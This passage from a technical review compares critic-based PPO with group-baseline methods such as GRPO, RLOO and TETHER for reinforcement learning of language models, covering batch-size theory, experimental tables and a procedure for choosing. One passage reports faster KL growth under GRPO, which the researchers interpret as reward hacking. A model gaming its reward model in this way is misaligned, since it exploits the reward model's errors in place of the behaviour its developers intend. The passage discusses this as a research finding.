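$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch removes the noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping usually lowers both $c$ and $\nu$, so PPO can be better with small batches and GRPO with large ones. Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which they cross. With the subscripts $G$ for GRPO and $P$ for PPO, it is

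$$B^* = \frac{\nu_G/c_G^2 - \nu_P/c_P^2}{1/c_P^2 - 1/c_G^2}$$

With invented values of $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$ for GRPO and $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 2{,}000$ for PPO, the expected cosine at a batch of 256 responses is 0.30 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at a batch of about 6,500. Less bootstrapping might raise PPO's alignment $c$ to 0.98 and its noise scale $\nu$ to 2,500, and GRPO would then overtake it at about 34,000. If PPO doesn't bootstrap at all, both alignments are 1. PPO then stays ahead at every batch size if its critic reduces noise, though its lead shrinks as batches get large.

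Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, using about two million trajectories to estimate each true gradient. The median error in the predicted cosine was 0.015 for Pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, but it had lower noise in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise, which is the reason for using one. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps. This fits the theory, in which the upper limit on noise grows in proportion to the number of steps when the total reward stays between 0 and 1.

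PPO used the length-adaptive λ described earlier, where a smaller α means more bootstrapping. In the table, one method is "ahead" if its average score leads by more than two standard errors, and otherwise the two are "level".

| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
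| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Level from 256 | PPO ahead at 65,536 | PPO ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
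| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

Each batch size tested was four times the previous one, so these thresholds are coarse. In most cases, longer episodes and lighter bootstrapping favoured PPO. HalfCheetah at 200 steps with α = 0.1 is an exception, perhaps because heavy bootstrapping reduces alignment more over a long episode.

The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B used up to 64 turns of shell commands and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests graded the result. The scores are averages on test benchmarks.

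| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 slightly outscored GRPO with a batch of 512 and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. That estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all 50 added to one run, PPO used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. When both used a batch of 2,048, their scores were level and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computation. The critic therefore reduces total computation only if it lets the developer generate fewer responses.

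The terminal results rest on one training run per setting. Their standard errors come from repeated evaluation of the same model, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. Each language task used only one starting model, one critic size and a fixed number of updates, and the researchers tested their theory against measured gradients only in the control tasks. Their critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution. This hardly mattered in mathematics, where using a critic without that information changed benchmark averages by no more than 0.3 points.

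### Giving the critic more information

Venkatraman and colleagues obtained larger gains from such information. They require the extra information to be independent of the current token given the text so far. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards meet this condition because the policy samples each response separately. A grader's comments on the current response don't, because they depend on its tokens. The resulting gradient is exactly unbiased only at λ = 1, which the main experiments used.

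The experiments used 4-billion-parameter models to compare the group mean, an ordinary critic and an informed critic, which received extra information. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, the informed critic received the correct answer. On Sudoku, played one cell per turn, it received the solved grid. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts a program's input or output, it received the three other responses in the group and their rewards. Training with the informed critic produced the highest training reward in every setting. The ordinary critic beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym, fell slightly below it on CodeIO and did clearly worse on Sudoku.

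The Sudoku result makes sense because an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while the informed critic only has to compare the grid with the solution.

For groups whose critic may still be poor, Venkatraman and colleagues propose TETHER, which mixes the leave-one-out average with the ordinary critic's prediction:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i + \rho\,V_\phi(s_{i,t})$$

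The mixing weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each batch, the algorithm finds the weight that would have predicted the batch's rewards best. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_{i,t}(R_i - b_i)\,(V_\phi(s_{i,t}) - b_i)}{\sum_{i,t}(V_\phi(s_{i,t}) - b_i)^2}$$

The new $\rho$ is 95% of the old one plus 5% of $\hat\rho$. It applies only from the next batch, because using it on the same batch would make each response's baseline depend on that response's own reward. In the earlier example, the response that scored 1.0 has a leave-one-out average of 0.6 and a value of 0.8 after its first token. With $\rho = 0.25$, the second token's baseline is 0.65 and its advantage is 0.35.

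TETHER was tested on the same three tasks and on formal proofs, and it beat the ordinary critic on all four. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and the proofs, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. Yet $\rho$ rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic eventually predicted rewards well there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that relying on the critic too early had already set the policy back. They pretrained their critics for only 20 steps, and a longer warm-up might have avoided the setback.

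In a further test, slightly lowering the policy's λ, from 1 to 0.999888, clearly improved training on Reasoning Gym with both kinds of critic. With this λ, the final reward has a weight of 0.4 at the first token of an 8,192-token response. At that length, it corresponds to an α of about 1.1 in the length-adaptive rule, which is within the range recommended earlier.

These results are training rewards from two or three seeds, not scores on separate benchmarks. The comparison matched the number of responses each method generated but not total computation, so it leaves out the computation the critic uses.

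### One attempt per prompt in long agent tasks

Sampling is slow when a model uses tools. One attempt at a coding task in *Li²SAO* can take 300 turns and an hour. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B on software tasks, *PEARL* (2026) found that generation took 81.8% of the running time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as training. Sampling in groups adds to the delay because no response can enter training until the slowest one in its group finishes. If one attempt in 20 is very slow, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt.

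Hou and colleagues avoid the wait by sampling one response per prompt and training on it as soon as it finishes. The policy may have changed several times by then, so they ignore any token whose probability has moved outside a fixed range since it was generated. The baseline comes from the pretrained, frequently updated critic described earlier.

This method was compared with GRPO at the same batch size of 128, which for GRPO meant eight responses to each of 16 prompts. Both used the same rule for ignoring tokens. Starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the critic method scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and GRPO scored 93.5%. The critic method also scored higher on BeyondAIME, a harder set (74.8% against 70.8%), and on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (29.8% against 27.0%). The two methods performed similarly for about 400 steps, then diverged.

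With one response per prompt, the critic method also used eight times as many prompts in each batch, which might explain part of its lead. But prompt variety alone wasn't enough, since the scores fell to 79.8% and 55.3% when the average of each prompt's last eight rewards replaced the critic. Predictions at every token also helped, with token-level training reaching 66.8% on BeyondAIME after 400 steps, against 62.8% for the better of two versions that gave each turn a single advantage. The lead over GRPO agrees with the terminal results of Wei and colleagues, where PPO was ahead at batches of 128 and 512.

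Hou and colleagues also trained a model to write in a requested style that changed twice during the run. Another language model judged quality and style. Rewards recovered faster with the critic than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. A group baseline would also have adjusted at once, but it requires several responses to the same prompt, which live use often doesn't provide.

### How much carries over to learned rewards

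Apart from that writing task, all these experiments reward answers that a program can check. Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not transfer to ordinary RLHF, where responses are shorter.

Response length matters because GRPO's noise grew with the number of steps. In mathematics, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO matched lightly bootstrapped PPO once batches reached 256 to 1,024. Chat responses are usually only a few hundred tokens long, and the InstructGPT runs used batches of 512. By extrapolation, a group baseline should do as well as a critic, or nearly as well, in ordinary chat training.

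Comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to a constant. This also favours groups, because they remove the constant at once, whereas a critic has to learn it. TETHER falls in between: if a prompt's constant is 2 and the critic has not learned it, TETHER's baseline is wrong by $2\rho$ instead of 2. A critic that is given the other responses and their scores, as on CodeIO, could infer the constant from them. Of the three kinds of extra information, only the other responses and their scores are always available with a reward model.

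A less noisy gradient also raises the reward model's score faster, including the part of the score that comes from the reward model's errors. A fair comparison of training with and without the critic therefore needs human judgements at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.

Direct comparisons of PPO with critic-free methods under a learned reward have given conflicting results. In *Back to Basics*, RLOO beat PPO, though PPO may have been poorly tuned, whereas in *VRPO* (2025), GRPO collapsed sooner than PPO. With the rubric judge in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a group baseline eventually caught up with the critic. None of these comparisons isolates the critic's effect at several batch sizes, although Wei and colleagues found that whether to keep the critic depends on batch size.

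Hu, Liu and colleagues compared critic-free methods using a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts and tested it on a chat benchmark. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6 with four. GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. Groups therefore may not be essential in chat training, even though they remove the prompt constants. The researchers tested PPO only on mathematics with tools, where it averaged 21.9%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 24.1% for REINFORCE++ with a group baseline.

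Some developers have kept the critic and others have dropped it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants of 2022 used PPO with a critic, according to Venkatraman and colleagues. Wei and colleagues say that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. Recent research on RLHF reflects this shift. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares its method with RLOO using two responses per prompt. However, Hou and colleagues report that the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, uses their single-response method with a critic. That choice was made for long agent tasks, so the model's developers may train differently on human preferences.

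### A procedure for choosing

1. Check whether the same prompt can be sampled several times. If it can't, as with live users, the choice is between a critic and REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt. For long agent tasks, the results of Hou and colleagues favour the critic. For chat, REINFORCE++ is the cheaper start, but its test under a reward model didn't include a critic.

2. Work out whether a critic fits in memory. If it doesn't, use RLOO or Dr. GRPO. A smaller critic may be an alternative, since the largest InstructGPT policy used one, but Wei and colleagues didn't study how critic size changes the batch size at which GRPO catches up.

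3. With a reward model and responses of up to about a thousand tokens, start with RLOO and at least four responses per prompt. Pairs are cheaper but give noisier advantages. The support comes from *Back to Basics* and from extrapolating the mathematics results. Evidence on how the choice depends on batch size is missing for learned rewards.

4. With checkable answers, consider length and batch size together. For answers of a few thousand tokens, a critic is likely to help below a batch of about 256, and a group baseline is the cheaper choice from about 1,024. For agent tasks of tens of thousands of tokens, prefer a critic below about 2,000 responses. The agent threshold comes from single training runs.

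5. Compare the cost of sampling with the cost of training. If responses are cheap, a larger batch can replace the critic. If each attempt takes minutes of tool use, pretrain a critic and use smaller batches. The calculation should include pretraining unless several runs share the critic. For long responses scored by a reward model, such as research reports, the cost argument is the same, but the experiments above don't test it.

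6. If groups are already available and a critic fits, try TETHER before relying on the critic alone. It starts from the group average, so a poor critic does less damage early on. Venkatraman and colleagues tested it only with checkable rewards.

7. Test the choice at equal GPU-hours, with more than one seed if possible. Under a reward model, have people compare the resulting policies at a similar KL divergence.
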